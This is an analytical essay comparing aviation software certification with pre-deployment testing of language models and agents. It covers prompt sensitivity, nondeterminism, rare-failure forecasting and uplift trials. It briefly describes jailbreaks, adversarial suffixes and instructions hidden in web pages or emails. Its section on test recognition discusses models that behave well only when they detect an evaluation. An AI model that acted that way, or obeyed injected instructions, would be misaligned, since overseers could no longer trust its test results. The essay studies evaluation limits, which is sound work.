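The concept papers are not binding. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules, a response to the European Union's AI Act, would set general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA also plans a second proposal, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but the proposal had not appeared as of September.

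The industry standard is late as well. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards body, is writing it under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. The standard is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178 does for ordinary software. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE has since listed the draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only software up to Level C. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

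The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, proposed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Pilots can ignore its suggestions, so it is Level D. The company described the network's domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this a "valuable pathfinder". Cofer works for Collins, and the stakes were deliberately low, but the project shows that a regulator and a manufacturer can agree on such evidence without a new standard.

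The FAA also objects that the ED-324 draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build the network and too little on evaluating the finished product. It wants requirements and evidence for properties such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. DO-178 raised the same question of how a good development process supports a claim about failures, but engineers could at least read the code it covered.

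*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report published in June 2026 on work done between 2021 and 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. This is somewhat at odds with the FAA's own roadmap, which gives preference to existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient. The report also examined run-time assurance, which would make safety depend less on the network.

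### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance puts a simple, trusted monitor around a component that nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It works in four steps:

1. A monitor measures something that matters for safety, such as the distance to the runway edge.
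2. It compares the measurement with a limit, set where the backup can still recover.
3. If the aircraft crosses the limit, a switch disconnects the complex controller.
4. A simpler backup, which engineers have verified by ordinary methods, brings the aircraft to a safe state.

Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. The main controller can provide better handling as long as it keeps the aircraft in states from which the secondary could take over. Engineers can work out which states those are with a Lyapunov proof, because the proof only has to cover the simpler secondary controller.

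The choice of limit depends on how quickly the backup works. Suppose that a network steers an aircraft along a runway, that the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and that the backup is to brake to a stop. The aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second and has turned slightly off course, so it is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. The monitor and brakes take 1 second to respond, and the aircraft then slows by 2 metres per second every second, stopping after another 5. It will drift

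1 + (1 × 5 ÷ 2) = 3.5 metres

before it stops, so the monitor must act no more than 6.5 metres from the centreline. At twice the speed and the same angle, the sideways drift is 2 metres per second and braking takes 10 seconds:

2 + (2 × 10 ÷ 2) = 12 metres

The aircraft would now leave the safe area even if the monitor acted at the centreline. Engineers would have to limit the speed, detect the wrong heading sooner or find a better backup.

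The monitor must also be able to detect danger. If it used the same camera as the network, fog could cause errors in both, so it would need another source of data, such as satellite navigation. The aircraft also needs a safe state to reach. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but one in the air needs a backup that can keep flying it. Even with a good backup, it is unclear how much credit a manufacturer would get in Europe, because EASA's 2024 paper allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside the AI component.

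Flight trials have used a human version of this arrangement. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights beginning in December 2022. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the trials. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights, so those flights could not show whether the pilots would have taken over in time if something had gone wrong.

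## Which of aviation's working conditions does a general-purpose AI meet?

The neural networks that aviation regulators are preparing to approve each do one job, and their developers freeze them before use. A large language model such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 can do many jobs for anyone who types in a request, or prompt. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. An agent is a system that lets such a model act, for example by searching the web, running code or issuing refunds.

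The table compares general-purpose AI systems with certified flight software on six conditions that make software easier to test and trust. Several of these conditions probably help explain aviation's good record.

| Condition | Certified flight software | Language models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded inputs | Yes, known sensors with known ranges | Only in length |
| Full specification | Nearly, though the gaps have caused accidents | Not for the model, partly for some products built on it |
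| Repeatable behaviour | Usually | Possible at a cost, but uncommon |
| Narrow task | Yes | Not for the model, but for some products |
| Stable design | Yes, between approved updates | Briefly, and memory and tools can change in between |
| Nobody searching for failures | Mostly | No |

### How many prompts are there?

If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt can hold any of 10⁵ tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, therefore has

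(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

possibilities. Nobody could test more than a vanishing share of them, but the same was true of much older software. Each of the AFTI/F-16's flight computers could hold so many different patterns in memory that a prompt would need about 5,800 tokens to match the number. The count alone therefore does not set language models apart.

Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts are also gibberish. If only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sensible prompts, still far too many to test. But testers don't need to try them all if the model handles similar prompts in similar ways. Trained networks do this to a large extent, which is why they can answer questions that were not in their training data.

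Engineers could test an amplifier at a few points because its response varied smoothly between them. The corresponding question for a language model is whether a small change in wording makes only a small change in the answer.

### Does rewording a prompt change the answer?

On average, rewording a prompt makes little difference, and some of the large effects reported in the past came from poor grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 wordings of the prompt. Under a rigid grading method, Gemma 2's accuracy on one set ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another AI model judged whether the answers were right in substance, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

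A steady average can hide changes in individual answers. Human graders checked 50 questions from each set, and only 73% got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. For the hardest science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, which is fair if the aim is to rank models. But the model still got more than a quarter of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others.

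Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found a similar pattern in refusals. They put 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese version, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. The average rate of unsafe answers changed little between forms, and no form was the most dangerous for every model. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

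Newer models can be much steadier, at least on simple problems. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of points and a 50% chance of 20 points. They varied the fixed amount to find where each model switched options. They then repeated this with 37 reworded versions of the problem and 31 others that added an irrelevant or unimportant sentence. With the most variable fifth of the results excluded, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9 points.

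Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the steadier models were just calculating the expected value, which doesn't depend on the wording. In realistic scenarios, models were less steady when the prompt left open whether to maximise a quantity or hold back for some unstated reason. Models' behaviour also changed with the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but when it was worth $10 million, the model would accept about 8% less than that to avoid the gamble. A tester who tried only small sums would not have predicted this.

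Other recent results are also mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 decision problems and found no reliable difference in the overall choices of four models. In *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent creatures, Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings.

A language model thus seems to fall between an amplifier and a program with thousands of branches. One test is fairly good evidence about the model's average answer to similar prompts, but weaker evidence about its answer to any particular prompt. That may be enough to measure ability, but an engineer trying to rule out a rare, dangerous answer needs to know how the model responds to individual prompts.

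### Specifying a task that could be anything

Before engineers verify a critical system such as an autopilot, they study the hazards of its particular use and set requirements to address them. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do most of this, because it doesn't know whether customers will use the model to plan holidays or advise patients. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, conclude that the companies that build products on the model have to do this work instead.

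Some of these products have narrow tasks. τ-bench, a test for agents, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent must check a customer's identity, make only authorised changes, charge or refund the right amount, and resist attempts to get round the airline's policy. These rules are clear, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) could count violations. The newest models committed far fewer, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

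A narrow task does not by itself limit the inputs, since a customer can still ask an AI refund agent about medicines. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that trained operators run many critical systems, whereas anyone may use a chatbot. Boeing misjudged how trained pilots would respond to MCAS, and the developer of a public chatbot has to predict how people with no training will respond.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes applying some of aviation's rules to the written instructions that govern an AI system. The instructions are fixed text, so a reviewer can check whether they state what counts as success, how someone will verify the results, and when the instructions expire. Zietsman is promoting his own framework. The checks still seem useful, but they would not show that the model follows the instructions.

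### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the system always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

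In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order of additions varies. The server processes requests together in groups called batches, and the size of a batch affects how the processor divides up the additions. That size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many people had assumed that the variation arose because the processor's cores finished their work in an unpredictable order, but the calculations that language models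 normally use give identical results every time for an identical batch.

The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%. A rounding difference can make "butter" the more likely word. The model then continues from "butter" instead of "eggs", and everything after it may change.

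Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

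Someone using a language model can't control or record the batch size, just as testers of the AFTI/F-16 couldn't control or record the timing differences between its computers. With language models, though, engineers know how to remove this source of variation.

Making answers repeatable slows the system down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the method. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. The paper reports that people use repeatable modes mostly for debugging and verification, and it proposes a method with less overhead that checks only the requests that need repeatable answers.

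### What remains when the randomness is gone

Repeatability helps engineers trace a failure, but it does not tell them what the system will do with a prompt they have not tried.

Zhou and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They gave two of their models each of the 370 original requests five times at temperature 0. The wording of the answers often varied, but no safe answer became unsafe. They then changed the form of the requests. For one model, 6.2% of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one, and for the other, 9.2% did. Making the models perfectly repeatable would not have prevented any of these failures.

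Testing only at temperature 0 can also mislead. If the released version picks tokens at random and gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred tries, a test that always takes the most probable token may never show it. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue for testing the whole range of a model's answers, and even oppose repeatability as a general goal. But a tester can sample varied answers and still make the test repeatable by recording the random choices and replaying them.

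Agents are harder to make repeatable because they take many steps, and each step affects the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and found low consistency in whether they succeeded. Their measure is strict. If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task scores

(2p − 1)²

so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1.

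Other tests found more consistency. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), repeated runs all agreed in 81% to 97% of cases. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except one about health. Consistency seems to be improving on many tasks, but a developer would have to measure it on the agent's particular task.

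### Memory, tools and new versions

A language model's weights normally stay fixed between releases, like those of the frozen networks that EASA would accept. But the system around the model can still act much like a controller that adapts in flight.

Everything earlier in a conversation is part of the model's input, so the same question may get a different answer after 50,000 tokens of discussion than it would at the start. Some systems also store notes between conversations. If a user asks in January for short answers without warnings and the system saves that request, it could affect an answer about medicines in June. Two people using the same model can therefore get different answers to the same question.

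Engineers can limit an adaptive controller's gain to a safe range, but nobody has an equivalent limit for stored text. However, people can read the text, delete it or switch the memory off, and developers can save a conversation and replay it when something goes wrong.

An agent can also change even if its model and memory stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues point out that companies move databases, change data formats and update the tools that agents use. Developers may retrain the model as well, and Joshi and colleagues warn that providers may release a new version under the same name without announcing it.

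Aviation has rules for a similar problem with the tools that engineers use to check flight software. Zietsman summarises them from DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. If nothing has changed, the tool's earlier approval still counts. If only the environment it runs in has changed, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse which parts of the approval still hold and redo the rest. That analysis is difficult for a retrained model, because training can change all the weights at once and nobody can identify which behaviours will stay the same.

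New AI models also arrive much more often than major innovations in aircraft, which come 10 or 20 years apart. Rabanser and colleagues tested models up to mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By 16 November, Mikaelson and colleagues were reporting results for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that released a new model every four months would release 45 in 15 years.

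Behaviour can change noticeably from one version to the next. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as more cautious about risk than most other leading models, and Opus 5.5 as even more cautious, with very high refusal rates. Test results for one version may therefore be poor evidence about its successor.

Heavy use partly makes up for a model's short time in service. A model that handled 100 million conversations a day would reach about 12 billion in four months, whereas an aircraft fleet takes decades to fly 100 million hours. But those conversations provide a safety record only if someone notices the failures, and users may not recognise a wrong answer or report it.

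### People who search for failures

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that aviation's approach to fault tolerance treats failures as natural, random events and not as the result of malice. Weather and worn parts can cause trouble for an aircraft without anyone intending it. But a public AI model has users who look for ways to make it fail, some out of curiosity and some to get help with a crime.

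This changes what a low failure rate means. Suppose one in 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden request gets a harmful answer. Among people who each ask once, about one in 10,000 will succeed. Someone who uses a program to try 30,000 rewordings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then share it with others.

Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that add gibberish strings, chosen by computer, to a prompt to make a model comply. Innocent users would almost never type such a string, so tests based on normal use would not include it.

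Better models do not remove the problem. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program trained to find rewordings of factual questions that make models answer wrongly. Stronger models usually made fewer mistakes on a single rewording, but the program could still find rewordings that produced wrong answers. Attackers can also target agents by hiding instructions in web pages or emails that the agents read.

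How much this matters depends on where the system runs. Aviation's assumption could be reasonable for a model that sorts a company's own maintenance reports, because attackers may never target it.

### What is easier to test about AI

All copies of a model have the same weights, so testers don't have to allow for differences in manufacture or wear, and a correction can reach every user quickly. This is an advantage over engines and pilots but not over flight software, whose copies are also identical and share the same faults.

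A more distinctive advantage is that a developer with enough computers can test thousands of copies of a language model at once. Butler and Finelli thought a project could afford to test about ten flight systems. If 1,000 copies each finish a conversation every ten seconds, they complete 8.64 million a day.

The tests can also be more realistic than those in the AFTI/F-16's simulator, which lacked real sensor noise. A chatbot's input is text, so testers can give it exactly what a user typed. Agents are harder to test realistically, because testers often have to simulate the websites, databases and people that the agents deal with.

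Someone also has to judge millions of answers, and developers increasingly use other AI models as graders. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a grader's instructions could change which model came first on a test of factual questions, but did not change the rankings on a test of conversation. Developers therefore need to test the graders as well as the models being graded.

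Finally, developers can look inside a model. They can record every number it calculates while producing an answer, change one, and see how the answer changes. Outside testers often can't, because companies keep the weights of many commercial models secret.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that aviation relies on near-complete knowledge of how a system works, and that a trained network is too opaque for access alone to provide that knowledge. This is a strong objection to certifying a model by inspecting it, but even partial understanding could make tests more informative. If researchers could show that a model handles a large group of prompts by the same internal process, a test of one prompt could stand for many others. Engineers had no comparable basis for generalizing from tests of adaptive flight controllers.

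## How much can pre-deployment evaluation show about a general-purpose AI?

A developer that runs 3,000 test conversations without a failure can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the model fails in at most 0.1% of conversations like them. If people have a billion such conversations a day, the model could still fail in as many as a million of them.

The true rate may be much lower, and most of the failures may be harmless, such as a recipe that leaves out the salt. But if a failure means giving dangerous instructions to someone who intends to use them, even one a day may be too many. To support a limit of one failure a day, the developer would need three billion test conversations without a failure. Flight software would need about as many hours of testing, which nobody could run, but three billion conversations with a language model are more feasible.

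### What three billion trials would cost

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by the group Epoch AI. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. At those two prices, three billion trials would cost

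3 × 10⁹ × $0.30 = $900 million

3 × 10⁹ × $0.0004 = $1.2 million

A large AI company could easily afford the second. If 100,000 copies of the model each finished a trial every ten seconds, the test would take about three and a half days. The lower price is for an inexpensive model answering short questions, but even at a hundred times that price, the test would cost $120 million. So the number of trials is often not the main limit for short conversations.

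More trials don't help if they leave out something that happens in real use. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is in a language the testers didn't include, and that the model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of those. A billion uses a day would then produce

10⁹ × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10,000

dangerous answers a day, and three billion trials in other languages would find none of them.

Evaluators also have to grade the answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, three billion trials will produce 300,000 false alarms, which would take people 5,000 hours to check at a minute each. A grader that always misses a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible but wrong dose of a medicine, does more damage, because running the test for longer will not reveal those failures.

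Testing is expensive when each task is long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, recently had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into a simulated company network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and three billion would cost about $500 billion. People would use a model for fewer tasks of this length, so the developer could accept a higher failure rate per task. But even if a model did only a million such tasks a day, it would take three million runs without a failure, at about $500 million, to support the claim that it fails at most once a day.

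Long tasks are also harder to grade, and short tests may be a poor substitute for them. AISI notes that even expert-level hacking exercises test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence across several computers.

A developer may want to know what a model can do, how often it misbehaves, or whether releasing it will cause harm. The same evaluation result can be good evidence on one of these questions and poor evidence on another.

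### What a model can do

A test of ability gives a lower bound on what a model can do. One success is enough to prove that the model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools, more time or a clearer request.

The simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra attacked is called Zero Energy, and it is AISI's hardest cyber range, or practice network for attacks. It has strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. There were 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would win 12 runs in a row only about once in 20 tries:

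0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

AISI can thus be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78% in the conditions of the test.

Those conditions were easier than AISI had intended. It disclosed that a setup error in the network let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off one standard protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. The result is a lower bound on what the models can do against this network from this starting position. The 78% figure does not establish a lower bound on their success against real companies, many of which have security staff who would respond.

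Other differences could make a real attack easier. Zorz notes that Zero Energy lacks the real users and accumulated old systems that can give an attacker a way in. AISI also said that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

We learn little about what else a model can do from a test it always passes. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also exceeded what AISI's tests could measure, which left wide uncertainty about how capable they were.

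A test can also show that a model is able to do something without showing how reliably it can do it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. This shows that the model can complete the range, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

To rule out a dangerous ability, a regulator needs an upper bound on what the model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy provide that bound only for the methods and budgets that AISI tried. The regulator also cannot search the model's weights for the ability the way engineers search flight software for code that no requirement calls for.

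### How often a model misbehaves

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. These figures are useful for comparing the two models, but they would have been different if OpenAI had chosen easier or harder jailbreaks, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra complies with 8.5% of all harmful requests.

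To estimate the number of failures from such a figure, a developer must also know how often people will send similar prompts. If 10,000 of a billion daily requests were like those in the test, the model would fail to refuse about 850 of them, or about 850,000 if ten million were.

A model may also fail after release even though testers saw no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for warning signs in the test prompts that did not produce a bad answer. A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses nearly every time may occasionally get dangerous instructions. The researchers call the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. They can calculate this probability for a particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities the model gives each successive token, without waiting for the model to produce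 the sentence.

Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few highest ones. Larger samples contain more extreme prompts. If p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then for large samples the method assumes that

−log p = c ÷ nᵏ

where c and k are numbers that depend on the model and the kind of harm. The researchers estimate them from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

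Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. According to the formula, it will halve again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
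| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, 100,000 prompts will probably include one that causes a failure about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared these with what they found in samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time,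 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of those tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts there correctly predicted when the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time. The method was again more accurate than the simpler one on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

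These results are promising, but they don't yet show that the method works at the scale of a public release. The researchers never checked a forecast for a sample more than about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase by a factor of a million, and the formula might stop fitting within that range. Butler and Finelli had the same doubt about extending a line through the failure rates of a program's first six bugs.

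The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those the model receives after deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest making this more likely by using conversations with earlier models or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the new model, and that people may find new uses for it. If so, the forecast would be based on prompts that differ from the ones the model receives.

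### If a model can recognise a test

Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, because a test may involve an invented company, unusually tidy documents, or a dilemma that few people would put to a chatbot. This matters for evaluation only if the model behaves differently as a result.

If a model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so whether or not it recognised the test. A failure to break in is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test and held back. Test recognition can make an estimate of how often a model misbehaves even less reliable. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in them, but acts as it would in real use in the other 10%. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are then informative, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. In practice, the testers wouldn't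 know which 300 to count.

If the model recognised every trial as a test, running more trials would not help. Three billion clean conversations would show only that it behaves well when it recognises a test. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues would also be too low, because they start from elicitation probabilities measured in tests. Their questions about power and shutdown gave the model two possible actions, one of them misaligned, and they acknowledge that its answers might not reflect how it responds to more open-ended prompts.

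The AFTI/F-16's engineers could have made their simulator more realistic by adding sensor noise. Testers of a language model would have to remove every clue that the model might use to recognize a test, and they may not know what those clues are.

### A certificate based on aviation

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for AI systems. A regulator sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer must then show, with a stated level of confidence, that the system's failure rate in those conditions is below the limit.

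Separating these steps is useful because how much risk the public should accept is a political question, and developers should not settle it quietly by choosing their own pass mark. An outside body could repeat the test without access to the model's weights and check whether the developer's claim was true.

The proposal uses an existing method called RoMA for the measurement. To test a network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, for example, the tester starts with an image the network gets right, makes many slightly altered copies, and records for each copy the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the tester can calculate from the curve how often they would be high enough to cause a mistake. If they don't, the tester first tries a mathematical transformation that may make them fit.

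Suppose the wrong-answer scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and about one billionth of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point. A sample of 1,000 altered images thus seems to support a claim that would otherwise require billions of trials.

Nearly all of that support comes from the assumption about the curve. Suppose one altered image in 10,000 triggers a different kind of mistake and gets a high wrong-answer score. A sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such image. In that case, the scores would look normal, and the calculated failure rate would be 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

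The assumption often fails for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores frequently did not fit a normal curve even after the transformation, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close. In one comparison, the method estimated that the model handled 94.44% of the altered sentences correctly, and the true figure was 94.61%. That accuracy would be good enough for many purposes, but not for confirming a failure rate of one in a billion, because the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that rate.

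If the scores do not fit, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of conditions until they do, for example by swapping words for others with similar meanings instead of adding typing errors. The certificate would then be valid for the narrower range. Users would still make typing errors, however, and the changes that suit the method may not be the ones that matter most.

To cover more than one image, the tester repeats the procedure on a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The proposal calculates this margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the number of images would have to be

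ln 100 ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At 0.04 cents each, those trials would cost over $900 trillion. Levy and Perl call the inequality "notoriously conservative", and it is a poor choice for failures this rare. Counting failures would give the same confidence after about 4.6 billion trials without one.

The paper's main example is a car's emergency braking system, to which it applies aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. But the method measures failures per altered image. If the camera took ten images a second, and any wrong answer counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times stricter than one in a billion. The paper presents the example as a proof of concept and reports no measured failure rate for it.

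Even a perfect measurement would cover only the conditions the tester sampled. The certificate does not cover new kinds of input or deliberate attacks. Those limits may be acceptable for a camera with one job, but new requests and deliberate attacks are part of normal use for a public chatbot.

### Whether release causes harm

A model may be able to help with something dangerous, and willing to do so, without making much practical difference. If releasing it does not change how many people try to cause harm, the additional harm is

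attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

If 1,000 people a year attempt some crime and the model raises their success rate by one percentage point, ten more crimes will succeed each year. If nobody attempts it, the model adds none, however capable it is. Tests of the model alone cannot establish the number of attempts, the change in success rate or the number of additional crimes.

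Researchers can estimate the difference in success rates by giving the model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Leading models were by then outperforming experts on written biology tests, which raised the worry that they could help beginners do dangerous work. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus. Of these participants, 77 were chosen at random and could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

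Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences across all participants was statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

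The trial is better evidence against relying on test scores or expert opinion alone. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI would finish, compared with 12% of those without. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike the experts who write test questions, may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, among others, for the view that researchers have not done enough to find out whether models with high scores actually help people in a laboratory.

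Even a much larger trial would leave most of the formula above unknown. This trial did not ask participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and it could not show how many people would attempt such work. AISI's results for Zero Energy are similarly incomplete. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs do not show what the public versions would do, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

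Trials with people are also slow compared with AI development. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and the researchers gave the AI group access to both. They published the results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst the most advanced models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them will have changed.

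## What could carry the weight that pre-deployment testing cannot?

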